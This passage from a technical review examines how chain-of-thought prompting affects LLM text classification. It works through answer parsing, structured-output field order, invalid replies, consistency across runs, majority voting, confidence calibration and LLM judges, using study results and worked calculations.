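A developer may not know that the order has changed. In an independent retest of Gemini 1.5 Flash, dylancastillo.co's *The good, the bad, and the ugly of Gemini’s structured outputs* (2024) traced a large drop in accuracy to Google's software library, which sorted the fields alphabetically. The schema listed "reasoning" before "answer", but the model had to write "answer" first. Renaming "answer" to "solution" put the reasoning first again. In a follow-up test, all 100 randomly generated schemas came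 back in alphabetical order. Google has since released a new library that seems to fix the problem, but the problem was not limited to one company's software. PyData Global's *Let Me Structure Freely?* (2025), the summary of a talk about Khan Academy's AI tutor, also describes how field order can distort structured output.

With the fields in the right order and some other improvements to the prompts, Gemini's zero-shot scores in the retest were:

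| Task | Free text | JSON requested in the prompt | JSON enforced by a schema |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 93.7% | 93.8% | 93.0% |
| Last letters | 82.7% | 80.0% | 81.3% |
| Shuffled Objects | 97.2% | 92.3% | 86.2% |

In the original study by Tam and colleagues, the enforced schema scored 47.8% on GSM8K and 0.7% on last letters. The order of the fields probably explains most of the difference, though the better prompts must have helped too. Field order doesn't explain the remaining 11-point gap on Shuffled Objects.

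### The rebuttal

The company .txt, which develops the constrained-decoding library Outlines, published Kurt's rebuttal, *Say What You Mean*, in November 2024. Kurt argued that the original study had compared different prompts as well as different formats. One of the JSON prompts for the last-letters task told the model only that it "must use the tool", without mentioning JSON, the fields or any particular tool.

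Kurt reran the three reasoning tasks on Llama 3 8B with what he considered proper prompts. Enforcing the structure raised accuracy from 77% to 78% on GSM8K, from 73% to 77% on last letters, and from 41% to 44% on Shuffled Objects. The company promotes the idea that structure helps, so it has an interest in the result, but it published the code.

These gains are small. The last-letters task had 150 test questions, so four points is about six questions. For both scores on that task, the model was told to answer in JSON, and the format was enforced for only one of them. The comparison therefore shows that enforcement did no harm, but not that JSON is better than free text. The last-letters prompt also included a solved example in the required format, which a zero-shot prompt wouldn't have.

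The most useful part of the rebuttal for reading labels involves no new model runs. Kurt took Llama's recorded free-text replies from one version of the last-letters test and scored them in three ways:

| How the program read the replies | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Strict rule: "answer is" followed by exactly four letters | 35% |
| A second language model picks out the answer | 57% |
| Flexible rule that allows for spaces, hyphens and quotation marks | 61% |

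The strict rule rejected replies such as "The answer is e-S-S-E". The model's replies are identical in all three rows, but the score varies by 26 points. The flexible rule may be slightly generous, because Kurt wrote it after looking at the replies the strict rule missed.

The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest, especially about classification, where Kurt cites the original study's finding that structure often helped. Tam and colleagues also tested GPT-4o mini with a newer OpenAI feature that guarantees replies follow the schema. With this feature, the model scored 91.7% on GSM8K, against 94.6% for free text, 81.8% against 82.9% on Shuffled Objects, and 86.1% against 83.1% on last letters. Each difference is smaller than the standard deviation of the free-text scores across prompts. Most of the large losses in the dispute seem to come from misplaced fields, vague prompts or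 unreadable replies, all of which a developer can check for.

### When the model doesn't follow the requested order

Without a schema, a model may ignore an instruction to reason first. *Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human–Robot Interactions?* (Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues, 2024) repeated three studies in which people had judged robots' behaviour. In one, people saw 16 situations, such as a robot knocking a box off a table, and rated from 1 to 5 whether the robot should apologise, explain itself, ask for help and so on. GPT-4's ratings had an average rank correlation of 0.82 with people's when it answered directly.

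Adding "Let's think step-by-step" lowered the correlation by 0.15. Some of GPT-4's replies contained no reasoning, and others gave it after the score, so the test partly compared direct answers with direct answers. Wachowiak and colleagues then changed the system message, a standing instruction that comes before the prompt, to require reasons before the score. GPT-4 complied, but the correlation was still 0.15 lower than with direct answering.

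The misplaced reasoning therefore doesn't explain the loss. Wachowiak and colleagues suggest that such ratings depend on intuition and personal preference rather than logic, which fits the earlier evidence that reasoning helps least on tasks that don't require working anything out. This evidence is limited to one model and 16 situations. Correlations also fell in the other two studies, by 0.12 and 0.24, but the usual prompts for those studies included an instruction to provide only the score. If that instruction stayed in the prompt, it conflicted with the request for reasoning.

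### First-token probabilities and written answers

A researcher can avoid parsing the reply by comparing the probabilities of the labels as the next token. However, the most probable label at that point may not be the one the model would go on to write. Suppose that the first token of a reply is "The" with a probability of 90%, "hateful" with 4% and "benign" with 2%. Comparing only the two labels, which together have 6% of the probability, makes the post look 67% likely to be hateful. But most replies would begin with "The", and most of those might end in "benign".

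Wachowiak and colleagues caution that probabilities leave out replies in which the model answers in a full sentence. This isn't always a serious problem. In earlier work by some of the same researchers, weighting scores by their probabilities when averaging them changed the results only slightly.

Chain-of-thought prompting makes the problem worse because the first token is the start of the reasoning. The label probabilities at that position are for a direct answer, which the model was not about to give. To benefit from the reasoning, the program has to let the model finish it, add an answer phrase like the one in the 2022 method, and read the label probabilities after that phrase.

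Many researchers can't use this approach. In *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) tested 19 current language models through online services and had to rely on what the models wrote, because none of the services returned usable token probabilities.

### Invalid replies in recent annotation work

Ibrahim and Zaki also counted the replies they couldn't use. They prompted each model zero-shot for a label and a confidence figure on 7,977 texts across 18 tasks, including emotion, stance, politeness and hate speech. The counts show how common unusable replies are in general, but not how many CoT adds, because the study did not compare CoT with direct answering.

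| Model | Invalid replies | Share of texts |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 392 | 4.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 375 | 4.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 312 | 3.9% |
| Median of the 19 models | 158 | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17 | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 | 0.1% |

Strong models can also give invalid replies. Claude Fable 5.1 was among the better classifiers in the study, but it gave more than 18 times as many invalid replies as Claude Opus 5.

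Ibrahim and Zaki excluded invalid replies from the scores. If a model gets 60% of its readable answers right and 4.9% of its replies are invalid, counting the invalid ones as wrong would lower its accuracy to about 57%. That three-point difference is larger than most of the effects of CoT on classification that Guo and colleagues measured. How researchers treat invalid replies could therefore change which of two prompts scores higher, particularly if one produces more of them.

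Reasoning can also use up the tokens needed for the answer. In a first run, the reasoning models Kimi K2.6 and GLM 5.3 returned many empty replies because they reached their token limit before writing a label. Ibrahim and Zaki then reran Kimi with reasoning turned off and GLM with reasoning set to low. Reasoning also reached the 128-token cap in 2022, but the second prompt still forced an answer, right or wrong, so the problem was harder to notice than an empty reply.

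In a separate check, enforcing a format through structured output removed almost all of the invalid replies, leaving only a handful, and changed accuracy by less than a point. The study also tested three decision models, a new type of model that chooses from a list of options instead of writing text. They gave no invalid answers in 23,703 calls, but a valid answer can still be wrong. The main decision model, TypeSafe's Jev, scored a median of 11.6 macro-F1 points below the best language model on each task.

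### When the parser fits the model

Answer extraction can distort results so badly that it could in principle explain the pattern of gains on mathematics and logic. To guard against this, Sprague and colleagues wrote a parser for each dataset and adjusted it for each model until few replies were unreadable.

Most of their datasets were multiple-choice, so they checked two that were not. MuSiQue's questions require combining several facts and take a short written answer. Because a correct answer can be worded in many ways, they used GPT-4o to judge whether each response matched the reference. CoT brought no overall improvement, even though the questions have several steps.

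BiGGen Bench requires longer responses, in which it is hard to separate the reasoning from the answer. Sprague and colleagues told the models to plan before responding, and had GPT-4o mini grade only the response, on a scale from 1 to 5. Planning slightly increased the share of responses that scored 4 or more. They had expected a larger gain because BiGGen Bench includes mathematics and other kinds of reasoning questions that had benefited from CoT in other formats. A plan may not be enough if the model doesn't also work through the steps.

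Sprague and colleagues conclude that the answer format has little effect on where CoT helps. Their results are good evidence that the overall pattern doesn't depend on multiple-choice questions. But they use "format" to mean the kind of answer a question requires, whereas the JSON dispute is about how a model has to write the same answer. Neither of the two extra datasets has a fixed set of labels.

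Tailored parsers also don't make every comparison reliable. Llama 3.1 8B still gave far more unreadable replies on CommonsenseQA with CoT than without. If the extra unreadable replies had been right as often as the model's direct answers, they would account for about 5.6 of the 6.4 points it lost with CoT. Anyone who keeps the raw replies can check a gain or loss this way, or rescore them under a second rule as Kurt did, without running the model again.

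## Repeated runs, reworded inputs and majority voting

A model can give the same text different labels on two runs, even when the prompt and the parsing rule stay the same. Chain-of-thought prompting adds another source of variation, because the model may reason differently each time. A common remedy is to sample several chains of thought and take the most frequent label, but this also makes some wrong labels more stable.

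### How reasoning adds variation

If x is the input, z a chain of thought and y a label, the probability that a run ends in y is

p(y | x) = Σ p(z | x) × p(y | x, z)

The sum covers every chain the model could write. In each term, the first factor is the probability that the model writes a particular chain, and the second is the probability that it then gives the label y.

Suppose a model is classifying a benign post that quotes a slur to condemn it. The model notices the quotation in 60% of its chains and focuses on the slur in the other 40%. It answers "benign" 95% of the time after the first kind of chain and 10% of the time after the second, so the overall probability of "benign" is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.61. Almost all of the uncertainty comes from which chain the model generates. If the software always took the most probable label at the end of each chain, the probability would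 still be 0.60.

A higher temperature makes the chains, and usually the labels, more varied. *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (2025) measured how well repeated runs agreed when labelling texts for patterns of irrational thinking. It used Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 when all runs agree and 0 when they agree no more often than by chance. With one type of prompt, GPT-4o's kappa over five runs fell from 0.63 at a temperature of 0.5 to 0.52 at 0.7, and GPT-4's fell from 0.78 to 0.73.

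CoT can raise average accuracy even when it makes answers vary more between runs. Suppose a model that answers directly gets the same 70 of 100 questions right on every run and the other 30 wrong. With CoT, it gets 50 right on every run and has a 60% chance of getting each of the others right. Its average accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, but over many runs the number of questions it always gets right falls from 70 to 50.

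### Right on average and right every time

Meincke and colleagues found this pattern in some models when they asked each question 25 times with each prompt. They used GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 PhD-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. They measured average accuracy and counted the questions that a model got right in all 25 trials, in at least 90% of them (23 trials) and in at least 51% (13 trials).

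The direct prompt told the model to answer without any explanation or thinking, and the CoT prompt said "Think step by step." The table shows the change from the direct prompt to the CoT prompt, in percentage points. The last three models are reasoning models.

| Model | Average accuracy | Questions right in all 25 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | +13.5 | Significant fall |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +11.7 | +10.1 |
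| GPT-4o | Between +4.4 and +11.7 | No significant change |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Between +4.4 and +11.7 | −17.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | +4.4 (not significant) | Significant fall |
| o4-mini | +3.1 | No significant change |
| o3-mini | +2.9 | No significant change |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −3.3 | −13.1 |

With CoT, Gemini 1.5 Pro became more accurate on average, but the number of questions it answered correctly in every run fell by 34. Meincke and colleagues conclude that CoT helps with difficult questions but can cause occasional errors on easy ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was an exception and improved on both measures.

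A model with a 98% chance of answering a question correctly would get it right in all 25 trials only 60% of the time, so even rare mistakes can greatly reduce the number of questions that meet the 100% threshold. Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 26 questions at that threshold but only 14 at the 90% threshold, which means the number of questions with 23 or 24 right answers rose by 12. Nearly half of the loss at the 100% threshold therefore came from one or two mistakes in 25 trials.

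Non-reasoning models took 35% to 600% longer to answer CoT requests than direct ones, an increase of about 5 to 15 seconds. Reasoning models took 20% to 80% longer, or 10 to 20 seconds, and gained about three points at most. When Meincke and colleagues left out both the instruction and the required answer format, most models reasoned briefly by default, so the CoT prompt made less difference.

These questions are much harder than most labelling tasks, and their options change with each question. The study is good evidence that consistency can fall without lowering average accuracy, but we can't infer from it how often this happens with a fixed set of labels.

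### Do repeated runs give the same label?

Few studies have measured how often repeated runs give the same label with and without a chain of thought. Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025) made the closest comparison in *Benchmarking the Thinking Mode of Multimodal Large Language Models in Clinical Tasks*. They asked two models 1,192 yes-or-no questions about medical images, such as whether a scan showed an aneurysm. Each model answered every question three times at a temperature of 0.8, with its thinking mode off and on, and the prompt allowed only "yes" or "no".

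| Model | Accuracy, off → on | Same answer in all three runs, off → on | Average thinking tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72.1% → 72.9% | 87.1% → 78.3% | 381 |
| Seed1.5-VL | 75.9% → 76.0% | 92.5% → 91.7% | 75 |

Thinking raised Gemini's accuracy by the equivalent of about 10 questions, but about 105 fewer questions got the same answer in all three runs. When three yes-or-no answers aren't unanimous, two of the three pairs disagree. Two Gemini runs would therefore differ, on average, on about 14.5% of the questions with thinking on and 8.6% with it off.

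Seed's loss of consistency amounted to only about 10 questions and could easily be chance. Gemini used five times as many thinking tokens, so longer reasoning may have given it more chances to diverge, though two models aren't enough to establish that. Several of the researchers work at ByteDance, which makes Seed. The experiment tested a built-in thinking mode, so a trigger phrase might have a different effect.

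*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) provides less direct evidence. It tested five models on 100 moral dilemmas, taking three samples per dilemma with thinking off and three with it on. The samples within a mode gave conflicting binary verdicts on 0 to 7 dilemmas, depending on the model and mode. Turning thinking on changed the majority verdict on 1 to 9 dilemmas, depending on the model. For some models, then, changing the mode altered about as many verdicts as rerunning the same prompt might.

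Adding "Let's think step by step" also went along with more stable scores in *Test-Retest Reliability of Large Language Models and Their Concordance With Human Experts* (Stadler, Bucichowski and colleagues, 2026). Each model graded 122 patient case summaries by medical students five times at a temperature of 0, on scales with two or three grades. GPT-4o and Mistral Large reached a kappa of at least 0.80 with every prompt except the plain zero-shot one, where the lowest kappa was 0.59. Claude Sonnet 4 was almost perfectly stable with all the prompts.

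This may have little to do with reasoning. The prompts required the models to output only the scores, and the software enforced that format, so the models may never have written a chain of thought. If so, the phrase affected stability just as any other change to the prompt might.

Comparisons between models don't show a simple pattern either. In *Comparative performance of GPT-4, GPT-o3, GPT-5, Gemini-3-Flash, and DeepSeek-R1 in ophthalmology*, the reasoning model o3 had the highest kappa over three runs (0.97), while GPT-4 reached 0.84 and GPT-5 only 0.67. In *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models*, Llama-3-8B gave the same binary answer in all three runs on all 60 cases, while DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, did so on 51. These models also differ in many ways besides whether they reason.

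*BrainBench* reports both average accuracy and the share of questions that a model got right on every run. GPT-4o mini averaged 39.7% but got only 24.0% of questions right every time. Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking had the smallest relative drop, from 80.3% to 74.0%, so a model that reasons at length can still be fairly consistent. The paper describes ten runs per question, but it also gives a total of 300 responses to 100 questions, which would be three runs each and fits the printed accuracies better. The share right every time would probably have been lower over ten runs.

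*All Models are Wrong, Some are Annotated* used GPT-5.2 for an ordinary annotation task, labeling files in biomedical repositories. About 4.6% of the files got different labels on repeated runs, 8% to 9% when the prompting strategy changed, and 11.4% to 13.6% when a smaller model replaced GPT-5.2.

Some studies repeat their runs but lack a direct-answer baseline. Gupta, Wright and Rodríguez-Pérez (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Improving LLM-Based Issue Classification through Domain-Informed Analysis*, ran six models three times on 428 software issue reports. The models classified each report as a bug inside the project, a bug caused by something outside it, or not a bug. All the prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning, so the study can't show whether direct answers would have varied less. Adding a direct prompt to a study like this would be simple.

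### Reworded questions

Rewording the input changes x, and with it the probability of every chain. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of rewording in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, using almost 53,000 questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks. GPT-4o mini wrote five paraphrases of each question, and 34 models answered the original and all five paraphrases. In the main test, the models answered directly and the researchers took the most probable answer, so there was no sampling noise.

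On average, models gave the same answer to all six versions of about 70% to 85% of the questions, depending on the benchmark. More accurate models were also more consistent among the larger models, but less consistent among the smaller ones, partly because a model that always picks the same option is perfectly consistent. Six of the 34 models scored about 24% on average, with nearly identical scores on each benchmark, as if they had always picked the same option.

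Lunardi and colleagues also tried CoT prompting, with five chains per question and a majority vote. Only some models could do this reliably, and others often invented reasoning steps. For the models that could, accuracy usually rose by less than 3%, while consistency fell by about 7%.

Some of the consistency lost with the five-chain vote may come from sampling and not from the paraphrases. The direct answers involved no sampling, whereas the result of a vote can change even if the wording stays the same. If each chain picks one answer 60% of the time and the other 40%, two five-chain votes disagree 43% of the time. Lunardi and colleagues describe the CoT test in one paragraph without detailed results, and they would have had to repeat the vote on the original wording to separate the two causes.

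Madur also tested paraphrases, using ten pairs of moral dilemmas. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.1 each gave matching verdicts on all ten pairs with thinking off and on nine with it on. The other three models scored the same in both modes. A difference of one pair in ten is too small to support any conclusion.

Neither study reworded the texts that a model had to classify. Rewording them well would be harder, because paraphrasing an ironic tweet might remove the irony that its label depends on.

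### What a majority vote does

Self-consistency, which Guo and colleagues credit to Wang and colleagues, samples K chains for the same input and takes the most common label. It can be understood as a way to estimate the sum over chains:

p(y | x) ≈ (number of chains that end in y) / K

A model could write too many chains of thought to add up all their probabilities, but it writes likely chains more often, so the share of sampled chains that end in a label estimates that label's probability. The estimate is rough when the sample is small. If the true probability is 0.7, the share in a sample of five chains has a standard error of about 0.2. Majority voting only has to identify the most probable label, which is easier than estimating its probability accurately.

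With two labels and five independent chains, the vote is right when at least three chains are right. If each chain has a 0.7 chance of being right, the probability is

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.84

The three terms are the chances that exactly three, four and five chains are right. The same calculation for other cases gives:

| Chance that one chain is right | Vote of 5 chains is right | Vote of 25 chains is right |
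|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| 0.7 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

If the model gets a text wrong more often than not, voting makes the wrong label more likely, and adding chains increases that likelihood further. The chains are independent only in that the model samples each one separately. They all come from the same model reading the same text, so voting won't correct a misunderstanding that affects most of them.

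Voting can therefore improve consistency much more than accuracy. Suppose a chain has a 0.7 chance of being right on half of the texts and a 0.4 chance on the rest. Voting over five chains raises average accuracy from 55% to 58%. The chance that two runs give the same label rises from 55% to 65%, partly because they agree more often on wrong labels. *Introducing HALC* (Reich, Thoms and Schrimpf, 2025), a guide to coding texts for social science, describes majority voting as an important way to get stable results. Researchers still need some human-labelled texts to check whether the stable labels are right.

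Voting can find the right answer to an arithmetic problem even when most chains are wrong, which it can't do on a two-label task. Wrong answers to a word problem can be many different numbers, so the right answer can win with 40% of the chains if no wrong number gets more than 10%. With two labels, all the wrong chains vote for the same label, so a right answer with 40% of the chains loses. In the 2022 study by Kojima and colleagues, self-consistency raised PaLM's accuracy on GSM8K from 43.0% with a single zero-shot chain to 70.1%. That gain is weak evidence of how much voting would help with sorting posts into hateful and benign.

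### Votes on class labels

Guo and colleagues included self-consistency in their tests of nine models on five classification datasets. The table gives macro-F1, averaged over the five datasets.

| Model | Direct answering | One chain | Vote over several chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 87.3 | 87.1 | 87.7 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 82.4 | 81.0 | 81.6 |
| Qwen3-Max | 82.4 | 82.5 | 84.3 |
| Kimi-K2 | 79.1 | 79.4 | 79.9 |
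| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 76.8 | 80.5 | 79.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 75.9 | 76.4 | 78.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77.5 | 71.6 | 75.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.8 | 73.9 | 78.0 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 60.3 | 67.6 | 66.5 |

Majority voting beat a single chain for seven of the nine models. On individual datasets, it raised the score by more than a point in 19 of 45 comparisons and lowered it by more than a point in 7. The five larger models scored an average of one point higher with voting than with direct answering, and half a point higher with a single chain than with direct answering.

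For Llama-3.1-8B, voting mostly reversed losses caused by reasoning. A single reasoning chain lowered its score on question types from 82.9 to 71.5, and voting brought it back to 82.9. On irony and sarcasm, voting recovered only part of the loss.

The sarcasm results show how voting can reinforce errors. As with the single-chain results, the published accuracy and macro-F1 are enough to estimate how many of the 1,200 non-sarcastic tweets each model wrongly flagged.

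| Model | Wrongly flagged, one chain | Wrongly flagged, vote | Macro-F1, one chain → vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 549 | 391 | 53.0 → 61.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 687 | 846 | 47.3 → 38.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 451 | 488 | 60.6 → 58.7 |

A single Qwen3-8B chain wrongly flagged 46% of these tweets, and voting reduced the errors. A single Gemma chain wrongly flagged 57%, and voting increased the errors, as expected when the error rate is above 50%. DeepSeek's error rate was 38%, but voting raised it slightly. This can happen if the errors are concentrated on certain tweets, because the vote will usually be wrong on a tweet that 60% of chains get wrong, even if the model is usually right across all the tweets.

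A vote can also override a correct direct answer. Guo and colleagues give an example from TREC, a question about which American river is known as the Big Muddy. The direct answer was the correct label, "location", but the vote gave "entity". Presumably most of the chains treated the river as a thing to name, another case of reasoning drifting from the dataset's labelling convention.

Guo and colleagues recommend direct answering and voting as the most stable methods because their macro-F1 scores varied least between runs. But that variation doesn't measure how often the labels agree, since two runs can have the same macro-F1 and mislabel different texts. The reported variation for voting is exactly zero on all five datasets with GPT-5.2 and on four of the five with Gemini-2.5-Flash, even though the temperature was 0.9. These zeros seem more likely to come from running the vote only once than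 from five runs with identical scores.

Voting uses many more tokens than direct answering. GPT-5.2 used an average of 1,058,046 tokens per run for the vote, about 13 times as many, and gained 0.4 points. Qwen3-8B used about eight times as many, but its score rose by 12 points.

A fairer baseline would use the same number of tokens on direct answers, word the prompt differently each time, and take the most common label. GPT-5.2 could have given about 13 direct answers with the tokens used for one vote. Guo and colleagues didn't test this, so part of the gain from voting over chains might be achievable without written reasoning.

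## Confidence, bias and the reasons given for a label

People who use a classifier on thousands of texts can't check every label. They may check only the labels given with low confidence, or read the model's reasoning and look for mistakes. Chain-of-thought prompting affects both checks, because it changes how confident the model appears and produces a reason for each label, though that reason may not be what led to the label.

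### Measuring calibration

Suppose a model gives 100 labels with 90% confidence and 70 of them are right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 20 points. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts all the labels into groups by confidence, measures this gap in each group and takes the weighted average:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of labels in group b, and N is the total number. If the same model gives another 300 labels with 60% confidence and gets 65% of them right, the gap in that group is 5 points. The ECE is then (100 × 20 + 300 × 5) / 400, or 8.75 points.

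A low ECE doesn't guarantee that confidence figures are useful. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) reports that GPT-4 with a zero-shot CoT prompt got 93.6% of GSM8K problems right and stated 100% confidence in every answer. Its ECE was only 6.4 points, but the figures couldn't help anyone find the wrong answers.

Researchers therefore also report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means confidence separates right from wrong answers perfectly, and 0.5 means it does no better than chance. GPT-4's identical figures would give exactly 0.5.

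### Confidence after an argument for one label

A label's probability after a chain of thought is the model's confidence given that chain, which can be very different from its confidence given the post alone. In the earlier example of a benign post that quotes a slur, 60% of the model's chains mention the quotation, and "benign" then has a probability of 95%. The other 40% focus on the slur, and "hateful" then has a probability of 90%. If a program always takes the more probable label, its average confidence on such posts would be 93% but its accuracy only 60%.

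*The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) reports this kind of inflation in models that handle images and text. The more often the final answer appeared in the reasoning, the more probable its token became. The paper attributes the increase to the model staying consistent with its own reasoning, not to better evidence for the answer.

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2025) tests whether token probabilities still separate right answers from wrong ones after zero-shot CoT. The table compares direct answering with CoT on three sets of multiple-choice questions.

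| Model and questions | Accuracy, direct → CoT | AUROC, direct → CoT |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, ARC-Challenge (science) | 90.5% → 97.7% | 0.86 → 0.77 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, CommonsenseQA | 90.2% → 95.0% | 0.80 → 0.75 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 80.8% → 91.6% | 0.80 → 0.76 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, ARC-Challenge | 67.4% → 87.9% | 0.78 → 0.70 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, CommonsenseQA | 59.3% → 72.4% | 0.73 → 0.68 |
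| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, MMLU | 54.6% → 77.4% | 0.72 → 0.64 |

Accuracy rose in every row, while AUROC fell. The models also became far more certain. The DeepSeek model's entropy, which measures how evenly probability is spread over the options, fell by about 90%, even though the model still got 12% to 28% of the questions wrong.

Part of the fall in AUROC may have a harmless cause. If reasoning mostly corrects low-confidence answers, the remaining mistakes will be those that had high confidence from the start. The Llama accuracies are also hard to reconcile with those of Sprague and colleagues, who found much lower CommonsenseQA scores for the same model, and a loss with CoT instead of a gain.

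In these tests, CoT removed so many errors that someone who accepts every answer would still be better off with it. The loss of AUROC matters more on labelling tasks where CoT doesn't raise accuracy, because the mistakes become harder to find but no fewer. Cheng and colleagues also tried several methods of detecting errors in written answers, and CoT interfered least with the methods that compare repeated answers to the same question.

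### Asking the model how sure it is

Many services don't provide token probabilities, so users ask the model to state its confidence as a number. Xiong and colleagues tested this on eight datasets covering arithmetic, common sense, law and other subjects. Most stated figures were between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five. The average ECE was 52 points for GPT-3, 38 for GPT-3.5 and 18 for GPT-4. Even GPT-4's AUROC was only 0.63.

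Zero-shot CoT reduced the calibration error, but largely because accuracy rose towards the stated confidence, which mostly stayed between 80% and 100%. Calibration can't improve in this way on a task where reasoning doesn't improve accuracy.

Agreement among several chains of thought was a better guide to whether an answer was right than the model's stated confidence. The table compares the two for GPT-3.5, with stated confidence taken after one chain and agreement measured across five.

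| Dataset | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, agreement of five chains |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| Business ethics | 0.56 | 0.79 |
| Date Understanding | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Professional law | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| StrategyQA | 0.60 | 0.61 |

StrategyQA is the only dataset in the table with two fixed answers, yes and no, and agreement hardly helped there. This is probably because all the wrong chains give the same answer when only two are possible, which also limits majority voting. The large gain on GSM8K is therefore a poor guide to how well agreement would flag mislabelled posts.

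### Scores from language models used as judges

Researchers often use a language model to judge the quality of another model's responses, for example on a scale from 1 to 9. This resembles classification, except that the labels have an order, so a program can average them.

Suppose a judge gives response A a score of 7 with a probability of 60% and 8 with 40%, while response B gets 7 with 90% and 8 with 10%. The most probable score is 7 for both, so they tie, but the averages are 7.4 and 7.1, which show a slight preference for A. If the judge first writes an argument that makes 7 almost certain for both responses, averaging no longer shows this preference.

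Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) found in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* that CoT narrows the spread of a judge model's scores. On RewardBench, a set of response pairs with known preferences, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's scores fell from 0.103 to 0.039 with CoT, on a 0-to-1 scale. When they used average scores, direct judging beat CoT in 30 of 40 comparisons. Llama-3.1-8B picked the better response 79.3% of the time without reasoning and 72.7% with it. GPT-4o's accuracy barely changed, at 88.0% without reasoning and 87.4% with it.

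CoT did help the smaller models when they had to name the better of two responses instead of scoring them. On another benchmark, MT-Bench, Prometheus-2-7B reached 75.4% with CoT and 33.4% without it. Wang and colleagues suggest that comparing two responses is harder for a small model, so the benefit of reasoning outweighs the lost information. Their CoT results use a single greedy chain for each prompt, and averaging the scores over several chains might restore some of the spread.

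Model judges trained to reason may behave differently. *From Generation to Judgment* (2024), a survey, reports that longer reasoning has significantly improved the accuracy and fairness of model judges.

### Do reasoning models know when they are wrong?

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with ordinary instruction-tuned models built on the same base models. Both kinds reasoned step by step, assessed their confidence and then chose one of ten confidence levels. The reasoning models were better calibrated on every measure in 33 of 36 comparisons. On NonambigQA, a set of factual questions, GLM-Z1's accuracy was 7 points lower than its ordinary counterpart's, but its expected calibration error (ECE) was also 3.7 points lower, so better calibration wasn't just a result of getting more answers right.

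To find out which part of the reasoning mattered, they edited the chains of thought of one model, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, and asked it again for an answer and a confidence level. The table gives the model's results on TriviaQA, another set of factual questions.

| Reasoning before the answer | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chain | 72.7% | 4.2 points | 0.78 |
| Only the steps that support the final answer | 73.1% | 16.1 points | 0.73 |
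| None | 69.7% | 15.0 points | 0.69 |

Removing the alternatives the model had considered and rejected left accuracy unchanged but made the model's ECE about as bad as without reasoning. This fits the earlier explanation that reasoning inflates confidence because a one-sided argument makes its conclusion look certain. A chain that examines other answers can lower the model's confidence when those answers seem plausible.

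Ordinary models usually write one-sided chains. In the same study, their calibration generally didn't improve as the chain went on. But when Yoon and colleagues put three examples of a reasoning model's chains in the prompt, GLM-4's ECE on TriviaQA fell from 15.0 to 2.9 points. Prompting a model to give the best case for each label might have a similar effect on classification, but they didn't test that.

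More recent work supports part of this result. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that stated confidence tracked correctness more closely in reasoning models, but the models it tested were still overconfident on some logical reasoning questions and underconfident on some easy ones. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (September 2026) still treated overconfidence in reasoning models as a problem that needed extra training to fix.

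Longer reasoning doesn't reliably improve calibration. Yoon and colleagues made models reason for longer by adding the word "Wait" to the end of their chains, and this didn't necessarily improve calibration. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) found that, on questions models got wrong at every level of reasoning effort, more effort made them more confident in their wrong answers. From low to high effort, ECE rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude. When every answer is wrong, ECE equals the average confidence, so this result doesn't show that calibration gets worse overall.

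Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, also found that models became more overconfident as the reasoning budget increased. The models had to judge how confident experts are in statements about climate and health, which differs somewhat from judging their own answers but is closer to a labelling task than trivia questions are. Letting the models search for evidence raised accuracy from 48.7% to 89.3%, so they mainly lacked information that reasoning could not supply.

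### Stereotypes and the "unknown" option

Reasoning can also lead a model to choose an answer when it should decline to. Shaikh, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On Second Thought, Let's Not Think Step by Step!*, tested this with three benchmarks about stereotypes. They turned each item into a choice between a stereotyped answer, its opposite and some version of "unknown". The items never contained enough information to decide, so "unknown" was always correct.

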